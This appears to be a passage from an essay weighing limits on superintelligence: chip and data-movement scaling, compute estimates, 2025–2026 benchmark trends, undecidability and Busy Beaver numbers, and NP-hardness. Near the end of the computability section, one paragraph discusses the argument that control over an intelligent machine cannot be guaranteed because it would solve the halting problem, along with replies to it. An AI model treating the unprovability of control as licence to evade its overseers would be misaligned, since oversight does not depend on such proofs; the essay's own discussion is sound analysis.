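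## Will chips and data centres stop improving too soon?

Physics allows machines far more powerful than today's, but engineers still have to find ways to build them. If affordable improvements run out, progress could stop before anyone reaches superintelligence. Dettmers made this argument about digital computers in a December 2025 essay, predicting "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computation and data.

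### Moving data costs more than computing

A chip keeps a little data in fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits, and more data further away. Dettmers points out that larger caches use the same technology as small ones but are slower, because signals have further to travel. He says that the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance, while arithmetic keeps needing fewer resources as transistors shrink. Memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. He says designers could easily fit in enough circuits for 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to make the extra speed useful.

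Energy figures support him. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy for one operation on 16-bit numbers at about 150 femtojoules, and for fetching a single bit from main memory at about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

Programmers reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each number they fetch many times. Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns means moving about 27 million numbers but doing 27 billion multiply-and-add steps, or a thousand steps for each number moved. The energy for fetching then falls to about 80 femtojoules a step, less than the arithmetic takes. This works well in training, which handles a lot of text at once, but less well when a finished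 model answers a single user, because the chip may use each number it fetches only once. Dettmers notes that companies need a great many users to run a large model efficiently.

### Rising costs and one-off gains

Dettmers also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. New ideas overlap with old ones, so most are refinements, and it gets harder to gather more material in one place. His main example is particle physics, where experiments now cost billions and have mostly ruled theories out.

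He says better GPUs used to hide this problem in AI. Each step in ability took several times more computation, but computation kept getting cheaper, so spending could grow slowly. He believes GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, though he gives no price data. In his view, the gains since then came from features that chip makers can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic on shorter numbers. Chips have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so little is left to cut. He expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

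In his section on superintelligence, he argues against the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. Even a machine that used resources better than people do, he says, would face the same rising costs and could do little to speed up the development and testing of new memory chips. He also considers the transformer, the design behind most current language models, close to physically optimal. He concludes that a superintelligence would fill gaps in what AI can do but would not extend the frontier.

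This is a serious argument against a runaway explosion, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't require one. Even if each step takes ten times the resources of the last, a machine can still get there slowly, provided that there are resources for enough steps. It would also help a great deal to improve systems in the domains where they still trail people, since they already outperform people in some domains and must do so in virtually all. Dettmers objects that general AI should include physical work such as folding laundry, but Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance.

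### How much better present chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimate how far energy efficiency can still improve in CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They add the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They put switching at between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, with 30 to 3,000 switches for one operation on 4-bit numbers. The energy to charge the wires depends on their length, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. The researchers repeatedly draw a random value for each quantity from a plausible range and get a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

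The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divide this by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, performed about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation in their estimate is a factor of five, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. GPUs had been doubling their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

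A real chip may gain less than this, because Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leave out moving data to and from memory, which is Dettmers's concern. Other technologies might gain more, since the estimate excludes reversible circuits, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. The estimate is a contingent limit on one technology, which was probably still about two orders of magnitude away from it.

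Energy was also a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore have cut the cost of computation substantially even if energy efficiency had stopped improving.

### How large a training run can get

Companies can also use more chips, but then the chips have to exchange more data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can be if it has to finish within three months.

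The first limit comes from dividing the work among chips. A large multiplication is like a cube whose volume represents the arithmetic and whose surface represents the data that chips have to move. If eight chips share it, each gets a cube half as wide, with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so each chip moves twice as much data for every step of arithmetic. With enough chips, moving data takes longer than computing, and the chips spend part of their time waiting. With most technology available in 2024, this begins at about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run up to then. The best specialised connections between machines could raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

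The second limit is delay. A model trains on one batch of text at a time and must adjust its connection strengths before starting the next. Within each batch, every layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. If a run has a billion batches, and each passes forwards and backwards through 100 layers, it takes 200 billion sequential steps. Finishing in three months would allow about 39 microseconds per step. Adding chips does not reduce the number of sequential steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that such delays rule out runs above about 10³¹ FLOP.

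The largest runs were growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the paper estimated that chips would start spending time waiting in about three years, around 2027, and that runs would reach the absolute barrier in about seven, around 2031. The earlier date is close to Dettmers's forecast, and for a similar reason. But chips that wait part of the time still do useful work, so larger runs would be less efficient but still possible.

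Better connections could raise the limits perhaps a hundredfold. After that, researchers would need models with fewer, wider layers, or training methods that work with much larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that both may be difficult. They don't guarantee that their limits will hold for a very different kind of model. A company willing to train for a year could also train a larger model than one that allows three months.

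### Fu's reply

Dan Fu published a reply to claims of a hardware wall in the same month as Dettmers's essay, and Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises it. Fu leads the company's research on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Together AI sells computing power and access to AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the view that better software will get much more out of existing chips.

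Fu says that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform. When finished models answer users, the figure is often below 10 per cent. Perfect use would give a fivefold gain in training and more than a tenfold gain in answering. Nobody will achieve perfect use, and even a fivefold gain would equal only about 13 months of growth at 4.2-fold a year. Some of the waste probably comes from the problem Dettmers describes, because chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data. Fu expects engineers to recover much of the unused capacity by designing software and hardware together and by training with 4-bit numbers.

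He also argues that the models people were using in December 2025 were trained on older chips, and that it was not yet clear what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could do. If so, a disappointing model that year was weak evidence that better hardware had stopped improving models.

### Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude

In March 2025, Forethought tried to estimate the total room for improvement, leaving aside human constraints such as regulation. It measured this in effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for how well the software uses it. A program that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

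| Source of improvement | Steps in the estimate | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match the brain's learning efficiency, then 4 to 10 to go beyond it | 9 to 15, midpoint 12 |
| Chip technology | from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | about 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply | about 5 |

Together these come to 23 orders of magnitude, and capturing all the Sun's energy would add nine more. Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

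Forethought starts its software estimate from a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. It then assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, because the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 would match the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, which gives the first five orders of magnitude in the estimate.

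The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 looks too high. The largest training runs used about 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2024. At growth of 4.2-fold a year, they would have reached only about 10²⁷ by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and would not reach 10²⁹ until about 2029. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also expect ordinary connections to leave chips waiting at about 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the figure given for GPT-6. Using 10²⁷ instead makes the gap between model and brain three orders of magnitude and lowers the midpoint for software from 12 to 10.

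The lifetime figure is uncertain too. It assumes the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years, and Carlsmith found the evidence on the brain's computation inconclusive. If the brain does a hundred times more than that, the gap shrinks by another two orders of magnitude. The figure also leaves out whatever computation evolution needed to shape the brain a child is born with.

The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude have the weakest support. Forethought argues that people spend little of their lives on focused study, that their learning material could be much better, and that evolution had to work within biological constraints. These are good reasons to think the brain is not the best possible learner, but we cannot estimate from them how much better a learner could be. Chollet and Cannell, who both think the brain is close to optimal in important respects, would put the number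 much lower.

Forethought's estimate for chips assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases only about ten bits, each at the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. A multiplier would need reversible logic to erase so few bits. Even with the most favourable switching values in the ranges given by Ho and colleagues, ordinary circuits could perform only about 3 × 10¹⁷ such operations per joule. That is about a hundredth of Forethought's figure, and it leaves room for efficiency to improve by between four and five orders of magnitude instead of six.

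The production estimate has two parts. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could grow a hundredfold. Forethought then multiplies the world's energy supply by 3,000, which is a physical ceiling for solar power rather than a plan. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, so this would mean capturing some 60,000, more than half of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface.

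Even cautious estimates leave much room for improvement. Software that only matches the brain would add three orders of magnitude, chips within present technology two, and growth in AI's share of electricity another two, for a total of seven. The total falls to five if the brain does a hundred times more computation than Forethought assumes. But if Dettmers is right about rising costs, each order of magnitude may add only one more step in ability.

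Closing the software gap could make AI more capable even if chips never improved again. By Forethought's figure, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP already uses as much computation as a thousand human lifetimes of learning. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain, given enough good material, could therefore fit a thousand lifetimes of learning into one system on existing hardware. Nobody knows how to write such software, but human brains already learn this efficiently, so learning at that efficiency is physically possible.

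### The record since December 2025

Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index, which gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 a score of 150. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025. The day after Dettmers published his essay, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. Scores rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024, and the two models' uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

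Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Comparisons with older scores are less exact because Epoch has changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has 153.1 points in one edition and 154.0 in another, but differences of that size would matter little beside a rise of 19 points in eleven months.

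METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also found rapid improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, according to a summary by Globaia. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment covers only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

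AI agents have improved less at work inside the companies than their test scores might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents can reliably complete in real work grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. His criticism counts against the steepest forecasts, but it does not support a plateau, because a rise from 13 to 35 per cent in seven months is rapid.

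Dettmers may still be right about chips, because much of this progress came from other sources. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies can achieve that growth by buying more chips, even if each dollar buys no more computation than before, but they cannot increase spending at that rate for long.

Better software has also contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the company's new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is a seller's claim about its own product, but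 it is consistent with Stewart (2026), who reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

Dettmers anticipated that software might matter more than hardware. He pointed to two small companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which he said had reached the frontier without many resources. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146.1 in November 2025, seven points below Gemini 3 Pro, or about half a year behind at the usual rate of progress. If companies can come that close with far fewer chips, a stall in chip technology need not stop AI from improving.

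One year of data cannot settle his forecast, because he allowed one or two more years of scaling from December 2025. The index could have risen throughout 2026 even if he is right. The evidence against a plateau in late 2025 is strong, but researchers cannot test his deadline until the end of 2027. If progress does slow then, they will have to find out whether chips were the cause, since a shortage of money, new regulation or a lack of good training data could also slow it.

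## What do undecidable problems rule out?

No computer can solve every problem, however fast it is or however much memory it has. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Mathematicians call this task the halting problem and describe it as undecidable, which means that no single algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every input.

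Some thinkers argue from results of this kind that machines can never match human mathematicians. Others argue from the same results that people can already understand anything a machine could, so no machine could be more than a faster version of us.

### Why no program solves the halting problem

Turing's proof assumes that a perfect checker exists and then constructs a program on which it fails.

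1. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. A programmer can use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P does when its input is its own text.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot be a perfect checker.

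Many other questions about programs are undecidable for the same reason. Suppose someone had a tool that could tell whether any given program ever prints "hello". They could use it to find out whether a program P stops by writing a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "hello". The new program prints the word only if P stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem. Henry Gordon Rice published the general result, now called Rice's theorem, in 1953. If a property depends only on a program's results, not its text, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

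Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then it can neither prove nor refute some statement about whole numbers. The halting theorem offers a quick explanation. If a system proved only truths and could settle every statement of the form "program P stops", a computer could go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the statement for a given program. That would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

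### No single method, but many solvable cases

Although every checker fails on some program, there is no single program on which they all fail. Any given program either stops or runs for ever, so a checker that always outputs "stops" or one that always outputs "runs for ever" is right about it, but the difficulty is in finding out which.

People often work out whether a particular program will stop. For example, a program that counts from one to ten obviously will. Programmers can also write programs that are easy to check, such as ones whose loops repeat a fixed number of times.

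The Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, give an idea of how far one can get with individual cases. They are defined using Turing machines, the simplified computers in Turing's proof. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each of which holds a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. For each state and symbol, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Some n-state machines that start on a tape of zeros eventually stop, and the Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these takes.

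No algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, anyone could run an n-state machine for S(n) steps and know that if it had not stopped by then, it never would.

| States | Busy Beaver number | What mathematicians know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 6, 21 and 107 | Proofs complete by 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | Proof in 2024 |
| 6 | more than 2↑↑↑5 | Open |
| 25 | unknown | A proof would settle Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742 |
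| 748 | unknown | No proof possible in standard set theory, if that theory is consistent |

Experts have often been too pessimistic about these numbers. In 1963 Radó called the situation for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady proved the value twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. An online group, most of whose members have no academic post, proved it in 2024 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*).

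They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. Running each one for up to 130 steps, and checking whether it had stopped or begun to repeat itself, settled nearly 97 per cent. For most of the others, the group wrote programs that look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine's rules never lead out of, and that contains no configuration where the machine stops. A machine with such a set must run for ever. All these programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, has verified the whole argument.

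### The sixth number and beyond

The sixth Busy Beaver number is far larger than the fifth. It exceeds 2↑↑↑5, which is a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that between five and six states the numbers jump from the millions to beyond anything in observable reality. Nobody could run the record-holding machine to its end, so mathematicians have to study it by reasoning.

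Whether a six-state machine stops can also depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics. One such machine, Antihydra, generates a sequence that starts at 8. An even number x leads to 3x/2 and an odd one to (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra stops if the sequence so far ever has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones, and otherwise runs forever. Nobody has been able to prove that it runs forever. But Blanchard and colleagues, treating odd and even as random, put the chance that it stops at less than one in 10^200,000,000, which is as good as a proof for almost any practical purpose.

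Blanchard and colleagues, following what they call a tradition, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Work on it is nevertheless moving quickly. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* (2026), from the same online group, listed 1,314 unsettled machines in January 2026, counting equivalent ones as one. By 30 October the number was down to 608, and AI had helped with many of the recent cases. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) presents a system based on Google's Gemini model that finds short arithmetic rules for how six-state machines behave and proves them correct. According to iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), the system did this for 11 previously undocumented machines, though whether they stop remains open.

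For large enough n, the value of S(n) cannot be proved in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, assuming ZF is consistent. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and stops only if it finds one. Anyone who could prove the value of S(748) in ZF could also prove in ZF that this machine never stops, and therefore that ZF is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a consistency proof unless ZF is inconsistent. Machines with 636 and 432 states may also work, but nobody had verified them when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. Aaronson conjectures that even the value of S(20) cannot be proved in ZF. Mathematicians can add stronger axioms, but each enlarged system has a similar limit at some larger n.

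On this one task, even a superintelligence might not get much further than people have. People have found the values up to S(5), and it might get no further than S(6) or S(7). But the steps differ greatly in difficulty. Finding S(25), or possibly an earlier value, would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. So a mind that got even a few values further than people have might have solved problems that have defeated mathematicians for centuries.

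### The argument that human minds escape

If undecidability limited machines but not people, it would be a strong argument against superintelligence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are not limited in this way, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Lucas and Penrose argue that no machine can match a human mathematician. Suppose a machine can prove everything that a certain mathematician could ever prove. Its proofs form a formal system, F. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. If F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine can never prove it. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

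The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, which the machine can prove too. To show that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Since F matches their own reasoning, they would have to know that this reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Nobody is in a position to know this. Gottlob Frege spent years working out axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902, while his second volume was being printed, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. A formal description of everything a mathematician's brain can do would be far harder to check than Frege's axioms.

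Penrose answered that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that their settled methods are sound. Mathematicians have good reason to trust those methods, but a long record without contradictions does not prove them sound. A machine could rely on the same record, and it could also make guesses and correct them later. Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems of this kind do not limit a machine that may make mistakes.

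For any reasoner, one can construct a statement that this reasoner cannot consistently assert but others can. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that the sentence is true and say so without contradicting themselves, but this is not evidence that they are cleverer than Lucas.

In *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018), Yasha Savelyev makes a related argument using Turing machines directly, without Gödel's theorem. He concludes that some human thought, and so some physical process in the brain, is not computable. But like Lucas and Penrose, he has to assume that human reasoning is sound, though in a weaker sense than they did.

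Physics also provides evidence against an uncomputable brain. The physicist Matthew Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, the view that no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). As far as physicists know, everything obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. The thesis is not a theorem, and a new theory of physics could overturn it. If it is right, it applies to brains as well as machines. Even if brains do use some unknown uncomputable process, engineers might one day build that process into a machine.

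Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve. We would expect the second if people have the same limits as machines. If people had special insight into such questions, we might also expect it to help with Antihydra, which neither mathematicians nor computers have solved. So unless we can know that our own reasoning is consistent, undecidability gives people no advantage over machines.

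### Powerful predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, found a limit that bears more directly on intelligence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method behind AIXI, learns every sequence that a computer can generate, but no computer can run it. Legg asks whether a computable predictor could be simple and nearly as general.

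Legg proves that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one predicted, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor's text and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough.

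His second result is that, for large n, a formal system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it can learn all sequences up to n bits. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then output the predictor. That program needs little more than the number n, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But the predictor has no description much shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction when n is large. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000 bits, about as much text as a short sentence.

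Legg's complexity requirement does not limit machines to near-human prediction. A data centre with an exabyte of storage holds about 8,000 times as many bits as Cannell estimates for the brain. The extra storage gives a machine room for more complexity than a brain has, though it does not by itself make the machine a better predictor. If the brain is computable, Legg's construction also applies to people, so for every person there is a sequence they would always predict wrongly.

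The sequences that require long predictors are also ones that nobody is likely to meet. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, once n is large enough. When n is 400, that limit is about 3 × 10¹²⁰ steps, more than Lloyd estimates the universe could have performed so far, so no physical computer could keep generating a sequence that exceeds it. Although short, Legg's predictor is impractical, because it tries an astronomical number of programs for each symbol.

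The second result limits what people can prove about a predictor, but not how well it can perform. Nobody has proved mathematically that the strongest chess programs beat grandmasters, but their games show that they do. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Similarly, a machine that designed its own successor might be unable to prove that the new version was better, but it could test it, as engineers do now.

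Confusing these two kinds of limit leads to mistakes about safety too. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that people cannot in general guarantee control over an intelligent machine, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. Matthew Fox partly disagrees. He finds that Rice's theorem does not generally apply to traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, so questions about them are not necessarily undecidable. Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, the designers of a particular machine do not need a method that works for all machines, and they may be able to choose a design they can check. If they cannot, that is a reason to worry about building a superintelligence, but not a reason to think it is impossible.

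### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, uses computability to argue that no mind could have thoughts permanently closed to humans. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are similarly universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. His evidence is that people explain things, such as the insides of stars, that had no bearing on their ancestors' survival. If he is right, a machine could exceed us only in speed and memory, and we could add both to our own minds with technology.

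The comparison with computers gives Deutsch's claim less support than it seems to. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program without understanding what it achieves. Very simple machines can also be universal in the computer scientist's sense. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with only 22 rules. With a long enough tape it could run any program that a data centre can, but nobody would call it as intelligent as the data centre's most capable AI. So Deutsch needs a separate kind of universality, in the creation of explanations. Human science is some evidence for it, but a few centuries of success cannot show that people can explain everything.

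In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern responds to the argument that a human can think whatever an AI can because both are equivalent to Turing machines. He points out that people lack a Turing machine's unlimited time and memory. He imagines an ant that, given galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them, might come to understand human civilisation. Real ants die long before that, and even the imaginary ant's understanding would be more in its notebooks than in the ant itself.

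Gwern's point about time doesn't depend on the comparison with ants, which Deutsch could call unfair because ants never crossed the threshold that people crossed. A language model with 100 billion connection strengths performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word it writes. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to work out one word.

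Deutsch's claim is about explanations, and understanding an explanation is usually much quicker than repeating every calculation behind it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have found it very hard to learn anything from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, expects it to help the field after serious rewriting. So people seem able to understand the proof eventually, as Deutsch would predict. But if machines produced such proofs every day, people would fall further behind, even if they could understand any one of them.

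Deutsch answers that people can use computers to keep up. They can, but the more work they hand over, the more the result depends on the machine's abilities instead of their own. Even if machines could exceed us only in speed and memory, as he believes, that would be enough for a speed superintelligence.

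## Do intractable problems keep machines near human level?

An algorithm that is certain to find the answer may still take far too long. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve its hardest cases grows faster than any polynomial (n², n³ and so on) in the size n of the input. Planning, scheduling and searching for proofs all appear to be intractable in general. Some critics of AI conclude that no machine could get far ahead of people at such tasks.

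### A guest list

Suppose a host has to decide which of Ann, Ben and Cal to invite, and has set five conditions:

1. At least one of the three comes.
2. Ann comes only if Ben does.
3. Ben comes only if Cal does.
4. The three do not all come together.
5. Cal does not come alone.

| Guests | First condition broken |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| Ann | 2 |
| Ben | 3 |
| Cal | 5 |
| Ann and Ben | 3 |
| Ann and Cal | 2 |
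| Ben and Cal | None |
| All three | 4 |

Computer scientists call this a satisfiability problem. Checking a proposed list means looking at each condition once, but finding a list that works may mean trying every possible list, and each extra guest doubles the number of lists. With 100 guests there are about 10³⁰ lists, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

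The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can always solve in a polynomial number of steps. NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in a polynomial number of steps. Whether a suitable guest list exists is a question in NP, because the list itself is the evidence. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem, so a quick general method for guest lists would also quickly solve everything else in NP. Researchers call problems in NP with this property NP-complete, and have found thousands of them. The guest-list problem has a quick method if every condition mentions at most two guests, but it is NP-complete if conditions may mention three.

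Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, though most computer scientists believe they are. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson says he is virtually certain of it. A commenter objected that people in the tenth century were just as sure that humans would never fly. Aaronson replied that those people could at least see birds flying, whereas nobody has seen anything solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

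### What more computation buys

If each additional guest doubles the computation needed, a thousand times more computation adds only about 10 guests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Even the 23 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate would add only about 76 guests.

| Steps for a problem of size n | With 1,000 times the computation | With 10²³ times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 32 times larger | 300 billion times larger |
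| n³ | 10 times larger | 50 million times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 10 more guests | 76 more guests |

A better method can help more than better hardware. When each condition mentions at most three guests, the best algorithms with a proven guarantee need roughly 1.308ⁿ steps for n guests. For 100 guests, that is about half a trillion steps instead of 10³⁰. The growth is still exponential, so with enough guests these algorithms also become hopeless in the worst case.

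### The argument from complexity

The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning against the idea that a machine could redesign itself into a superintelligence in a very short time. Gwern sets out the premises that a broader version of the argument would need:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-complete or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
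3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, so do all AIs together.

The argument would imply that AI can never change the world much. Bostrom defines superintelligence by its performance, not its effects on the world, so only the argument's premises about what agents can solve are relevant to whether superintelligence is possible.

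Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made a similar argument. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on them need never fear losing their jobs. He also named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Gwern points out that these games are computationally hard in the same way that was supposed to protect mathematicians.

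### Worst cases and typical cases

An NP-complete problem has some very hard cases, but many others are manageable. In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman has to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns home. According to Gwern, researchers have found exact solutions for cases with as many as 85,900 cities. The mathematician William Cook and his colleagues found the shortest walk through 49,687 British pubs, about 63,740 kilometres long. The number of possible routes through the pubs has more than 211,000 digits.

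Cook's group used programs that find a good route and then prove that no shorter one exists, without trying every route. For the proof, the programs solve an easier problem in which a route may use fractions of a road, such as half of one and half of another. The best answer can't be longer than the shortest real route, so it gives a minimum. The programs then raise the minimum by adding conditions that every real route meets but the fractional answer breaks. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into separate cases. Once the minimum equals the length of the route already found, that route must be the shortest.

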